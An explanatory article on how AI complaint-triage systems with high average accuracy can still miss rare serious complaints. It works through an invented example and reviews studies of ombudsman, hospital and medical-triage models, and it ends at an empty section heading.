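# Rare serious cases missed by AI triage systems with good average performance

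## What complaint triage does, and how a good average hides missed serious complaints

Triage means sorting incoming cases by urgency or seriousness before anyone deals with them in full. Emergency departments triage patients on arrival, and ombudsmen, health inspectorates, hospitals and banks do much the same with complaints. Most complaints concern delays, bills or rudeness, but a small share concern abuse, fraud or danger to life, and staff have to find those before they have read everything properly. An AI triage system is software that does some of this sorting, usually from the text of the complaint.

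Escalating a complaint means sending it to a person or team that handles serious cases. A triage system can fail to escalate a serious complaint, which is a miss (a false negative), or escalate one that is not serious, which is a false alarm (a false positive). A false alarm wastes some of a caseworker's time, but a miss can leave a patient in the care of the person who harmed them, and nobody in the office knows that the complaint was missed.

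A triage system can be right about nearly every complaint and still miss a large share of the serious ones. Serious complaints are rare, so a score averaged over all complaints mostly reflects how well the system handles minor ones.

Serious complaints need a written definition, because the text of a complaint alone doesn't settle whether it is serious. In *Triaging Patient Complaints*, Elmessiry, Cooper and colleagues (2017) sorted 14,335 complaints from American hospitals by whether they concerned a physician's practice. Those that did not were put in a class that normally needs no medical escalation. One example came from a woman with asthma who sat in an emergency room for 35 minutes with a severe allergic reaction while a nurse called seven people ahead of her. The label is correct for that study because the complaint is about nurses, not a doctor, but a patient safety team would want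 to read it the same evening. A serious complaint is therefore one that staff should escalate under their own office's definition, whatever its tone.

### What goes in and what comes out

The input is mostly text, often written by someone other than the complainant, and the software never receives details that the note-taker leaves out. At the complaints desk of the Dutch Health and Youth Care Inspectorate, two-thirds of the complaints in 2017 came by telephone, and staff wrote a summary of each call (Hendrickx, Voets and colleagues, 2021, *Using Text Mining Techniques to Identify Health Care Providers*). In the hospitals that Elmessiry and colleagues studied, the staff who recorded complaints sometimes added their own remarks, such as "the patient was angry".

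Some systems use recorded facts as well as text, or instead of it. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Informed Complaint Management in Neurosurgery*, built a model from 975 complaints at a hospital in Changsha, China. Its four inputs are whether the patient had been in intensive care, whether an attempt to place a drain or catheter (or to do a lumbar puncture) had failed, whether the records showed trouble in communication before the complaint, and whether the complainant was angry when first complaining. It estimates the probability that a complaint will grow into a dispute needing hospital-level handling or beyond, as 161 of the 975 did. The researchers used only facts on record by the day of the first complaint. This excluded final costs and the outcome of mediation, which would have predicted the result well but are not known when a complaint comes in.

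The output can be a yes-or-no label, a level on a scale, a probability like this one, or only a summary that a person reads before setting a priority. If it is a probability, the office also needs a threshold above which it escalates a case. Zhang and colleagues tried 0.20. On complaints from later years than those used to build the model, two in three flags were false alarms, so they recommend using the model to prompt senior review, not as a stand-alone classifier.

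### Who uses AI to sort complaints

Australia's national ombudsman uses AI in triage. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *AI Transparency Statement*, updated in April 2026, AI writes short summaries of complaints, which help staff find the right team and put the most urgent complaints first. The office never uses these summaries to decide what action to take. But if a summary leaves out the one sentence that mentions an injury, the person setting the priority may not learn of the injury until much later.

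The United Kingdom's Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman (PHSO) investigates complaints about the National Health Service in England and about government departments. PHSO's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) ethics and transparency policy* (2026), adopted in February, bars AI from deciding complaints that have passed triage but permits automated decisions during triage. PHSO accepts legal responsibility for any such decisions and promises human reviews as a safeguard, but the policy is not evidence that it is making them. Staff must report incidents such as reliance on an inaccurate AI summary that no caseworker has checked.

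The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman has been called the Public Service Ombudsman since 1 October 2026, with its legal powers unchanged. Its *Business plan 2026 to 2027* includes making its "Public Value Model" automated and "assisted by AI". The ombudsman uses this model to decide which cases to prioritise, according to *The work and performance of the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman*, from the parliamentary summary site Beyond the Vote. The plan's stated aim is to better understand themes and trends in casework, which is much more limited than letting software choose the cases.

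The Public Service Ombudsman publishes its criteria in *How we prioritise cases to have the most impact*. The first is the severity of the injustice, which staff judge from what the complainant said. Others include whether the person needs extra support to use the service and whether the problem could be affecting many people. The same page reports that complaints going on to further investigation rose 31% in a year, and such increases are the usual reason for wanting faster triage. Judging severity from the complainant's account puts people at a disadvantage if they understate a serious harm or mention it only in passing, whether a person or a program reads the complaint.

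In the private sector, the UK Financial Ombudsman Service reports in *Embracing AI's transformational impact on consumer complaints* that many financial firms are also starting to use AI to triage cases. New Zealand's Office of the Ombudsman reports in *Ombudsman's office releases new guidance on official information* (2026) that its investigators are seeing a growing number of complaints that appear to be AI-written.

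### One month in an invented complaints office

A hypothetical office receives 10,000 complaints in one month, and 200 of them are serious. In 160 of these, the complainant states the harm plainly, as in *the night nurse hit my father*. In the other 40, the harm comes up only indirectly, often inside a complaint about something else, as in *Dad's glasses are broken again, nobody can tell me how, and he goes quiet when the night nurse comes in*. An AI system reads all 10,000 complaints and escalates 458.

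| Complaints | Number | Escalated | Not escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious, harm stated plainly | 160 | 152 | 8 |
| Serious, harm mentioned indirectly | 40 | 12 | 28 |
| Not serious | 9,800 | 294 | 9,506 |
| All | 10,000 | 458 | 9,542 |

Prevalence is the share of all cases that are serious, here 200 in 10,000, or 2%.

Accuracy is the share of all cases that the system gets right, counting both the serious complaints that it escalates and the other complaints that it leaves alone:

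accuracy = (164 + 9,506) / 10,000 = 96.7%

Recall is the share of serious cases that the system escalates. Medical papers call it sensitivity. One minus recall is the miss rate.

recall = 164 / 200 = 82%

Precision is the share of escalated cases that are serious:

precision = 164 / 458 = 36%

In the same month, then, the system misclassifies 3.3% of all complaints and misses 18% of the serious ones. The 36 missed complaints are among the 9,542 that it did not escalate, or about one in 265. A caseworker who occasionally checks a few of those 9,542 will usually find no missed serious complaints.

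Precision is 36%, so nearly two of every three complaints sent to the serious-cases desk do not belong there. Precision this low is hard to avoid when only 2% of complaints are serious. The system wrongly flags about 3% of the complaints that are not serious, but there are 49 times as many of those as serious ones. Staff will notice these false alarms more readily than missed serious complaints, because someone opens each flagged complaint and sees that it is not serious.

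### Why the average barely moves

Accuracy is an average over groups, and each group counts in proportion to its size. For any division of the complaints into groups that do not overlap,

overall error = the sum, over all groups, of (the group's share of cases × the group's error rate)

In the invented office the system errs on 5% of the plainly stated serious complaints, 70% of the indirect ones and 3% of the rest:

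0.016 × 5% + 0.004 × 70% + 0.98 × 3% = 0.08% + 0.28% + 2.94% = 3.30%

In the middle term, a very high error rate of 70% adds only 0.28 percentage points to the overall error, because indirect complaints are only 0.4% of the total. Yet they account for 28 of the 36 misses. Catching all 40 indirect complaints would raise accuracy from 96.70% to 96.98%, and missing all 40 would lower it to 96.58%. No group can move the average by more than its share of the cases, which here is 0.4 points.

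Cutting the false alarm rate on ordinary complaints from 3.0% to 2.7% would raise accuracy by 0.29 points, slightly more than handling the indirect group perfectly would. Ordinary complaints make up most of the cases, so a developer trying to raise accuracy has good reason to work on false alarms, even though the harm comes from mishandling the indirect group.

Recall is a much better measure than accuracy because it excludes the 9,800 ordinary complaints, which are the largest source of dilution. But recall is also an average. The system catches 95% of the plainly stated serious complaints and 30% of the indirect ones, and because there are four times as many plainly stated ones, its overall recall is 82%. An office that replaces accuracy with overall recall on its dashboard can therefore still overlook how poorly the system handles indirect complaints.

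### A better score with more misses

Now suppose that the supplier delivers a new version. It raises 49 fewer false alarms and misses 10 more serious complaints.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 294 | 245 |
| Misses | 36 | 46 |
| Accuracy | 96.7% | 97.1% |
| Precision | 36% | 39% |
| F1 score | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Recall | 82% | 77% |

Three of the four scores improve, including F1, which combines precision and recall into one number (twice their product, divided by their sum). People often recommend F1 when one class is rare. If all ten additional misses were indirect complaints, the system would now catch 2 of those 40, and someone could still truthfully write in a release note that accuracy, precision and F1 had improved.

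Accuracy goes up because it counts every error equally, and the new version removes 49 false alarms while adding 10 misses. Whether the office is better off depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. The two versions break even if a miss is 4.9 times as bad, so the new version is the wrong choice for anyone who thinks a missed assault on a patient is at least five times as bad as an unnecessary half-hour of reading.

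Because accuracy counts a missed serious complaint and a false alarm as equal errors, a system that escalates nothing would beat both versions. It would be right about all 9,800 ordinary complaints and score 98.0%. Whatever the numbers, a triage system gains one correct answer over this do-nothing system for each serious complaint it catches and loses one for each false alarm it raises. It therefore has higher accuracy only if it catches more serious complaints than it raises false alarms, which means its precision must be above 50%. Many useful triage systems will not meet that threshold, because an office that cares about misses should be willing to read many false alarms to avoid one miss.

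Elmessiry and colleagues avoided this problem mainly because their classes were more balanced. Their best classifier had an accuracy of 82%, a recall of 76% and a specificity of 87% (the share of other complaints that it correctly leaves alone). Accuracy always lies between recall and specificity, and prevalence determines where, so these figures imply that roughly half of the complaints belonged to the class the researchers wanted to find. Accuracy is a fair summary when the classes are similar in size, but at a prevalence of 2% it almost equals specificity, and recall barely affects it.

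Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can also have a better overall score but worse recall on severe cases. *Structure vs. Chain-of-Thought* (2026) compares ways of getting such models to grade posts by the severity of the writer's depression. One test set holds 706 posts, of which 56 are severe and 513 are in the mildest class. With the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, one set-up found 71% of the severe posts but only 32% of the mildest class. Another, which counts criteria and applies thresholds fixed in advance, found 2% of the severe posts and 84% of the mildest class. Weighting each class's recall by its size gives an overall accuracy of about 33% for the first set-up and 67% for the second. Neither should be deployed, but a team choosing between them on accuracy would wrongly pick the second, which misses almost all the severe posts. The paper's main measure, weighted kappa, corrects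 for chance agreement and penalises large errors more than small ones, but it has the same problem, because the set-ups that score highest on it also have lower recall on the most severe class and higher recall on the most common one.

Two systems with similar average scores can also miss quite different cases. *Bug Severity Classification with Fine-Tuned Open LLMs* (2026) tests language models on software bug reports, which developers triage much as an office triages complaints. After further training on the task, Llama 3 found 36% of the critical reports, while Qwen 2.5 found 69% but only 21% of the minor ones. The models' aggregate scores differed less than these figures for each class.

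### The Dutch inspectorate's complaints

The clearest published case involving complaints comes from the Netherlands, where the inspectorate's contact point has taken complaints about health care from the public since 2014. Staff judge each complaint by hand. They refer most people to a local complaints officer or a disputes body, and pass on to inspectors only the most serious matters, which are major safety risks, fraud, misconduct and sexual harassment. Hendrickx and colleagues tested whether software could learn those judgments from the text. Of 22,509 complaints from 2014 to 2017, they kept the 3,319 from the first half of 2017 for testing and trained the software on the rest.

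The study used two definitions of "severe". Under the "Triage" label, a complaint was severe if the contact point had sent it to an inspector, which happened to about 13% of complaints. Under the stricter "Decision" label, it was severe only if the inspectorate then took action, which happened to about 6%.

The method that worked best was simple. It represents each complaint as a "bag of words", a list of the words and short phrases it contains, without their order. A naive Bayes classifier then compares how common each word or phrase was in past severe complaints and in other past complaints. It combines these comparisons, as if the words occurred independently, to estimate how likely the new complaint is to be severe. The researchers dropped any phrase that occurred in fewer than five complaints. Scores for emotional tone did not help.

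On the "Decision" label, 205 of the 3,319 test complaints were severe. The classifier caught 96 of them and missed 109, a recall of 47%. It also raised 124 false alarms and correctly labelled the other 2,990 complaints "not severe". Its accuracy was 93.0%, but labelling every complaint "not severe" would have been 93.8% accurate. On the "Triage" label, the classifier was also less accurate than flagging nothing, at 86.9% against 87.3%. Precision was below 50% on both labels, so the classifier's flags added more errors than they removed.

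The classifier is still useful. On the "Decision" label, 44% of the complaints it flagged were severe, against 6% of complaints in general, so an inspector with time to read only 220 of the 3,319 would do far better with its list than with a random one. Its AUC, the area under a curve that plots recall against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold, was 0.81. This means that the classifier has a 0.81 chance of scoring a randomly chosen severe complaint higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Random guessing would get 0.5. AUC is more informative than accuracy for comparing classifiers because it doesn't depend on how common severe complaints are. But it is also an average over the severe complaints. If a classifier ranked four-fifths of them almost perfectly, at 0.99, and the remaining fifth no better than chance, its AUC would still be 0.89.

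Hendrickx and colleagues acknowledge the weakness. In their abstract, they call the recall "only reasonable" and attribute it to the skewed classes. They also suggest that a system for practical use should aim for completeness at the expense of precision, whereas they had tuned theirs for F1. But the abstract reports the accuracy of 87% to 93% first. It also gives 2,658 and 2,990 as the numbers of complaints classified correctly, though these figures count only the complaints correctly classified as not severe and omit the severe ones that the classifier caught. The error is easy to overlook because it caught so few.

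The 109 misses can be counted only because people had already read and judged every complaint. An office that lets software decide which complaints people read can't count its misses unless it arranges another check.

### Newer models, same arithmetic

Language models, which process whole sentences in context, have replaced this kind of word counting in most new work. But Li, Shu and colleagues (2025) still chose word counts in *An Intelligent System for Classifying Patient Complaints Using Machine Learning*, partly because staff can see which words produced a result. Their best classifier averaged 91% accuracy on complaints from a second hospital, but they advise caution with its results for one of the four categories, complaints about staff's sense of responsibility. That category was the rarest, with 86 records, compared with 719 for the most common.

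A different model can still have high accuracy while missing most serious complaints. *Classifying Patient Complaints Using Artificial Intelligence–Powered Large Language Models* (Koh, Wong and colleagues, 2025) tested three language models, now well out of date, on 1,816 complaints from public clinics in Singapore. Trained coders had rated 378 of the complaints as high severity. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best of the three on that level, with an accuracy of 78.9% and an F1 score of 0.29. Labelling no complaint as high severity would have given an accuracy of 79.2%. The model's two scores imply that it found roughly 78 of the 378, about one in five, even though it was given the correct category of each complaint as a hint. Only one complaint involved major harm, and the researchers left it out of the scoring because a single case is too few to calculate a rate from. That is statistically reasonable,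 but it means the complaint involving the worst harm did not affect any of the published scores.

Later models do better, though there is less evidence on complaints than on medical triage. Medical studies often report under-triage, which means giving a case a lower urgency level than it should have. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) found that the system did well in the middle of the urgency scale but under-triaged 52% of emergencies. The gap was much smaller in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which compared models on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4.7% of all 150 cases and 8% of the 50 high-risk ones, while Grok 4.1 under-triaged 13.3% and 22%. Part of the difference between the overall and high-risk rates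 comes from the measure itself, because cases that belong at the lowest level cannot be under-triaged but still count in the overall rate. ChatGPT-5.5's 8% is also only four cases, so one more error would have raised it to 10%.

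## Why misses gather in rare and unusually worded complaints

In the invented office, 28 of the 36 misses come from the 40 complaints that mention the harm only indirectly. Tests of real triage systems show similar clusters. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports 23 answers in which a chatbot rated an emergency too low. All 23 came from nine written cases, and 17 involved the same kind of danger, a deteriorating psychiatric illness. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), which covers 10,030 emergency visits, under-triage clustered among patients at the most urgent of five levels. One tool rated 45.1% of those patients at level 3 or less urgent.

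Misses can cluster in these complaints for at least five reasons. Averaging over examples during training and errors in past labels matter most when an office trains a classifier on its own old complaints. Misleading surface signs, serious facts hidden in long messages, and limited knowledge of rare situations also affect a ready-made language model that the office instructs but does not train.

### Rare complaints barely move the model

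Training changes a model's internal numbers in small steps. Each step reduces the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's outputs are, averaged over the training examples. Like the overall error rate, this average splits by group:

training step = the sum, over all groups, of (the group's share of examples × the step that would suit that group)

If the training data look like the invented month, indirect complaints have a weight of 0.004 in this sum and ordinary complaints a weight of 0.98. Where the two groups use the same words, the model learns what those words mean mostly from the ordinary complaints.

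Suppose that 66 of the 10,000 complaints mention broken glasses, and that 6 of these are really about abuse. If nothing else in the text distinguishes those 6, the model minimizes its average loss by giving all 66 a 9% probability of being serious. That estimate is statistically correct and more than four times the office's overall rate of 2%, but a system that escalates at 50% would still miss all 6 abuse cases. Better training on the same information would not change this, though lowering the threshold below 9% would.

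The weight of 0.004 understates the group's influence later in training. Once the model handles ordinary complaints well, they affect its updates less and the remaining errors account for a larger share, so a large model can eventually fit all 40 indirect complaints. But it may do so by memorising them, which doesn't help it recognise new ones. Simpler models are less likely even to memorise them. The Dutch inspectorate's classifier ignored any phrase found in fewer than five complaints, so it could not use a telling phrase that appeared in only four.

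### Past oversights become labels

A classifier also needs examples labelled "serious" or "not serious", and the easiest labels to get are an office's own records of what it escalated. If staff overlooked a serious complaint that was worded indirectly, it enters the training data labelled "not serious".

The same records can hide the resulting error. Suppose staff also overlooked the same 28 indirect complaints that the system misses. Their records would show 172 serious complaints instead of 200. The system would have caught 164 of those 172, so its measured recall would be 95% instead of 82%. Collecting more records would not help, because staff would overlook the same kinds of complaints every year.

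The Dutch "Triage" label relied on staff judgment, since it counted a complaint as severe if staff had sent it to an inspector. Labels based on later outcomes avoid this problem only if the outcome doesn't depend on the complainant. The neurosurgery model from Changsha predicts which complaints will become disputes, but a family that gives up after one letter never has a dispute, however bad the injury.

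Hospital triage decisions are an imperfect standard too. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites research on triage errors by nurses across American emergency departments, which found disparities against Black and Hispanic patients. A model trained to match nurses' decisions will tend to reproduce those disparities.

### Anger and legal words stand in for harm

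A complaint classifier has only the text, so it relies on whatever wording went along with the label in the past. In many offices this will include angry language, threats to call a lawyer and words such as *negligence*. These are useful signs on average, because people with a serious grievance are often angry. They are missing from a letter like this: *I should be grateful if someone could check the dose my mother received on Tuesday, as she has not properly woken since.*

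Researchers call such a sign a shortcut. Chest X-ray software has used one too, detecting collapsed lungs more reliably when the image also showed the tube that doctors insert to treat them.

It is unclear how much complaint classifiers depend on anger. The Changsha model uses anger as one of its four inputs. That is reasonable for predicting disputes, since angry people pursue them, but it would be a poor way to find injuries. In the Dutch study, however, scores for emotional tone did not improve predictions.

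A chatbot can also miss an unfamiliar sign of danger by focusing on a familiar one. One case in the psychiatric test described a severely depressed single parent whose three young children lacked adequate food and safe supervision. Of the 15 chatbots, only Qwen3-235B-A22B rated the case's urgency too low. According to the audit in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, its stated reasons gave more weight to the parent's lack of intent to self-harm than to the danger to the children.

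### The MIT study of reworded messages

If surface signs matter this much, changing only the wording of a message should change the advice. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested this in *The Medium is the Message* (2025), using 61 cancer cases that GPT-4 wrote, each with a patient's question, and 147 health questions from Reddit. They left out conditions tied to one sex, so that a patient's gender should make no difference.

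The researchers made nine altered versions of each message, keeping the medical facts the same. Two versions swapped or removed the patient's gender. Two changed the tone, making it uncertain or "colorful", meaning more dramatic and expressive. The others added exclamations, typos or extra spaces, or put the text in all lower or upper case.

Four models answered each version three times: GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and Palmyra-Med, which is built for medicine. The researchers extracted from each answer whether the patient should manage at home, come in for a visit, or get a test or other resource. The models' answers vary somewhat from run to run, so the researchers subtracted the changes they saw when they repeated the original message.

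The table gives the results for managing at home, averaged over the four models, in percentage points above that baseline. The last column counts changes to self-care where clinicians thought the patient needed more.

| Change to the message | Advice changed | Changed to self-care | Wrongly changed to self-care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
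| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| Average of all nine | 7.3 | 4.6 | 4.1 |

The MIT News article *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* overstated the result as a 7 to 9 percent increase in advice to self-manage. Changes in advice in either direction rose by roughly 7 points, while changes towards self-care rose by between 4 and 5 points. The smaller increase is still worrying because nearly all of it consists of wrong changes. Overall accuracy did not change, so other errors must have become less common.

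When messages contained extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male ones. Across most rewordings, they were also more likely to wrongly advise against a visit when the patient was a woman. Advice about managing at home was less stable for men in several versions, but more of the wrong switches to self-care affected women. Similar gaps appeared when the researchers removed all gender markers and grouped patients by the gender the model inferred.

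In a separate test of 1,333 exam-style cases, some presented as conversations, rewording lowered the share of correct diagnoses by about 7 percentage points.

The study has real weaknesses. Llama 3 wrote four of the nine kinds of rewording and also extracted the recommendations from the answers. Clinicians' judgments were available for only 80% of the cancer cases and 60% of the Reddit posts. The models are also old, with GPT-4 dating from 2023 and Llama 3 from 2024. Gourabathina and colleagues say they wanted to show that answers change, and do not claim that a given rewording will reliably shift the answers in one direction.

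### How clinicians compare

In a follow-up, *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) tested whether people are as easily swayed as models. They gave 800 original and altered texts to four models of the same generation and to 36 medical students, whom they called "clinicians". Changes in gender and tone affected the models' recommendations more than the students'. The study measured consistency, not whether the recommendations were correct.

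The students' recommendations changed more than the other group's when the text was an AI-written summary of a conversation. They recommended self-care over 30% more often than for the original case description, and tests or other resources about 20% less often. The researchers suggest that the summaries may have left out or played down relevant facts. Ombudsman staff who read AI summaries of complaints could be misled in the same way.

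In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with ten qualified physicians and five models, including GPT-4o. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority view of three physicians on the original message. On unaltered messages, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and individual physicians 90.5%. With colorful language, GPT-4o's accuracy was 10 points lower and Qwen2.5-32B's was 16 points lower.

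Part of that drop may come from harder cases, because the researchers changed the tone only of patient-written messages, on which physicians were also less accurate. A better comparison uses only cases where the physicians' majority verdict stayed the same after rewording. On those, GPT-4o lost 3.6 points on average and Qwen 13.0, while the physicians gained 0.8. The models therefore changed their advice in cases where the physicians' majority verdict did not change. Selecting cases this way partly guarantees the physicians' stability, so their result doesn't show how steady doctors are in general.

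The newer study differs from the 2025 one in two important ways. Its models tended to recommend too much care, and rewording often made this worse, whereas the earlier study found more wrong advice to stay at home. Most differences between male and female patients were not statistically significant, although MedGemma-27B, a medical model, was consistently worse at judging whether a visit was needed when the patient was a woman. So the evidence that wording affects these models is fairly strong, but the direction of the effect varies, and the disadvantage for women may be specific to certain models. None of the models in either study is close to the best models of late 2026.

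### A serious fact inside a complaint about something else

The complaint about Dad's broken glasses looks like a lost or damaged property complaint, but the worrying part is half a sentence at the end. Someone writing a longer letter might describe parking and meals for two pages before mentioning that a patient was found on the floor. On the telephone, the caller may mention the worrying part only after the call handler has chosen a category.

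Srirag and colleagues tested something similar in emergency triage with newer models. They converted hospital records into 425 simulated conversations between a nurse and a patient, each with a known urgency level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. Six models rated the urgency after the first four turns, which contain the chief complaint (the patient's stated reason for coming), and again at four later points. They also rated the written records for comparison. The scores are weighted kappas, where 1 is perfect agreement with the correct level and 0 is no better than chance.

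| Model | Written record | First four turns | Whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.35 |

No model clearly benefited from the rest of the conversation, and the two Qwen models clearly got worse. Every model under-triaged the most urgent cases at every point. Turning on step-by-step reasoning mostly didn't help.

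The conversations contained the information needed for triage. Three emergency clinicians read 50 of them and could choose at each point whether to decide or wait. They tended to wait, and each scored about 0.9. Most of the models decided by the halfway point, and the best scored 0.295. The models could also pick out the relevant facts. In the later turns of the most urgent conversations, Claude and GPT-5.5 agreed on an average of 3.8 warning signs, compared with 1.8 in the least urgent. Yet in the four models whose probabilities the researchers could inspect, the probability of the correct triage level fell as the conversation went on, typically by a factor of two to six. A model can therefore recognise danger without acting on it, and *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) attributes much under-triage to a model's unstated priorities.

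Srirag and colleagues conclude that the models anchor on the chief complaint, meaning they give too much weight to the first information they receive. Their evidence is that deleting the first four turns lowered early agreement by up to 0.21, while deleting later turns made almost no difference. But by the end of the conversation, the loss from deleting the opening had shrunk to between 0.01 and 0.09, and for Claude, GPT-5.5 and the larger Gemma it was too small to distinguish from zero. The study therefore provides stronger evidence that models neglect later facts than that the opening topic limits their performance.

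The simulated conversations probably also make the problem look worse than it is. On 50 conversations written by clinicians, the models' final scores were between 0.48 and 0.63. Still, all six models did fairly well on records in which a nurse had already picked out the facts from the conversation, and a complaint letter is more like a conversation than one of these records.

### Situations that are rare in the training text

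A language model learns from text in which some situations are common and others almost absent, even if it has never seen a particular office's complaints. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) surveys research on what happens to the rare ones. A fact's expected effect on the model during training is proportional to how often the fact appears, and later updates from common material can overwrite what the model learned. The model can also often reduce its loss by predicting something generic, which is usually right, instead of the rare correct answer.

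The software that splits text into pieces for the model also breaks rare names and words from smaller languages into fragments, while keeping common English words whole. Later training on human feedback uses a small set of mostly common questions and can leave the model vague or overcautious about obscure ones.

In one study covered by the survey, open-source models failed to identify about 60% of rare diseases, even when the prompt included the relevant signs. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that models are least robust on the rarest and most ambiguous clinical terms.

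A complaint might say that *they put her chemo in the tube in her back instead of the one in her arm*. To recognize the danger, a reader needs to know that some cancer drugs are fatal when injected near the spine. The best current models have very probably learned this, because the error is well documented, and Badhe and colleagues cite evidence that larger models retain more rare facts. The lack of local knowledge is a more lasting problem. If staff remember that the same night nurse featured in two earlier complaints, a vague third one looks serious, but no general-purpose model will have learned about the earlier complaints from public text.

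### Rare situations and minorities of people

Misses can concentrate in rare situations, such as a drug given by the wrong route, or among small groups of people, such as those writing in a second language. The two overlap when a group describes harm in ways the system handles badly.

Suppose that 20 of the 200 serious complaints come from second-language writers. If a fifth of these 20 are indirect, as in the office as a whole, the system's recall for this group is 82%, the same as for everyone else. If half are indirect, because the writers hesitate to accuse anyone, the group's recall falls to about 63%, while recall for other people is 84%. The system treats indirect complaints the same way in both cases, so the gap comes entirely from how often each group writes indirectly.

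Interviews in *Designing Beyond Language* (2025) give some reason to expect such a difference. Patient navigators, who help people with limited English get health care, described clients who hold back information because they fear judgment and are reluctant to contradict staff because they respect authority. Words for parts of the body, such as *stomach* or *chest*, can also differ slightly between Spanish speakers from different countries.

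People complaining for someone else face a related difficulty, since they often did not see what happened and may try to explain it away. *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) simulated users of three health chatbots in India, South Africa and Kenya, where many users write in a second language or mix languages. The chatbots recognised emergencies at first but backed down when the user made light of the symptoms without adding new facts. In one exchange, a mother reported that her child, who had an ear infection, now had a bad headache and was sensitive to light. These are possible signs of meningitis, but the chatbot agreed that, because it was late, the clinic could wait until morning. A triage system could make the same mistake with a complaint that ends *I'm sure the staff are doing their best*.

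The evidence that second-language writers suffer more misses in complaint triage is indirect. The MIT researchers used typos and extra spaces to imitate people with limited English, but these may not reflect how such people write. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, tested 34 models on writing tasks and found that misspellings did not carry over into the answers, but weaknesses in vocabulary and rhetoric did. Answers to the least fluent prompts were substantially worse than answers to the most fluent ones. *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models* (2026) also found that medical diagnosis differed with the language of the prompt. Neither study measured complaint triage, but both results make it plausible that triage is worse for second-language writers.

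*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) tests whether models change their ratings when told which group a patient belongs to. For a version of Qwen2.5-7B with extra training for triage, describing the patient as a non-English speaker or as needing an interpreter changed the rating in 5.4% of cases, and describing the patient as an English speaker changed it in 6.3%. This is reassuring about the label, but the rest of the text stayed the same, so it is little evidence of how the model would rate a letter that a second-language speaker actually wrote. Other work that Srirag and colleagues cite found that models gave marginalised patients *higher* urgency when the medical facts were the same. A system could therefore be overcautious about patients it can identify as belonging to a minority and still miss the harm that they describe indirectly.

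Equal results across groups of people are no evidence that a system handles rare situations well. When first-language and second-language writers each word a fifth of their serious complaints indirectly, recall is the same for both groups, but the system still misses most of the indirect complaints.

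## Building a test set with enough serious complaints in it

A real office has to estimate how many serious complaints its system misses, whereas the 36 misses in the example were invented. For the estimate, it needs a test set, which is a collection of complaints that people have already read and judged. Developers keep the test set out of the training data so that the system cannot have memorised the answers. The office's staff must first agree on what "serious" means, and then find enough serious complaints to test.

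### A written definition of "serious"

A useful model is the Healthcare Complaints Analysis Tool, which two psychologists at the London School of Economics developed using 1,081 complaints to British hospitals. In the tool's manual, Gillespie and Reader (2015), in *Healthcare Complaints Analysis Tool*, sort problems into seven categories and give examples of each at three levels of severity. These are a few of them, slightly reworded:

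| Category | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Staff gave medication slightly late | Staff forgot to give medication | Staff gave the wrong medication |
| Environment | Patients argued | One patient bullied another | One patient assaulted another |
| Institutional processes | Nobody returned phone calls | Nobody answered a complaint | Nobody responded to an emergency call |
| Respect and patient rights | A staff member lost their temper | A staff member intimidated a patient | Staff discriminated against a patient |

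Examples like these help because two readers are more consistent when they compare a letter with an example than when they apply a word like "severe". The manual also has a separate scale for harm, from 0 to 5. If a nurse notices a dangerous drug error in time, the problem is severe even though nobody was hurt. An office that escalates only complaints about actual injuries would not escalate that complaint, despite the warning it contains.

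However, Gillespie and Reader designed the tool to track trends across many complaints, and they say it is not meant for managing individual letters. Its severity levels are also not comparable across categories. In the environment category, bed bugs and an assault by another patient both count as high severity, while intimidation by a member of staff is only medium in its own category. An office that borrows the scale therefore has to decide which levels to escalate in each category.

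Indirect complaints are harder to label. Under the manual's rule, readers rely on the words in the letter and don't draw inferences, which makes two readers more likely to agree. But they would probably label the letter about Dad's broken glasses as just a complaint about damaged property. An office can keep the rule and still catch this letter if its definition lists the facts that count, such as unexplained damage or injury, or a change in someone's behaviour around a particular member of staff. A reviewer can then justify the label by pointing to words in the letter.

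The office also needs a short list of complaints that it must never miss, whatever else the letter contains. The invented office might list complaints about a possible assault or sexual misconduct by staff, a death or life-threatening injury that poor care may have caused, or a person who is still in danger. Each item needs its own test cases, however rarely it comes up. The researchers in Singapore had only one complaint about major harm, so they could not measure how well their models handled such complaints.

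### Two reviewers and a rule for disagreements

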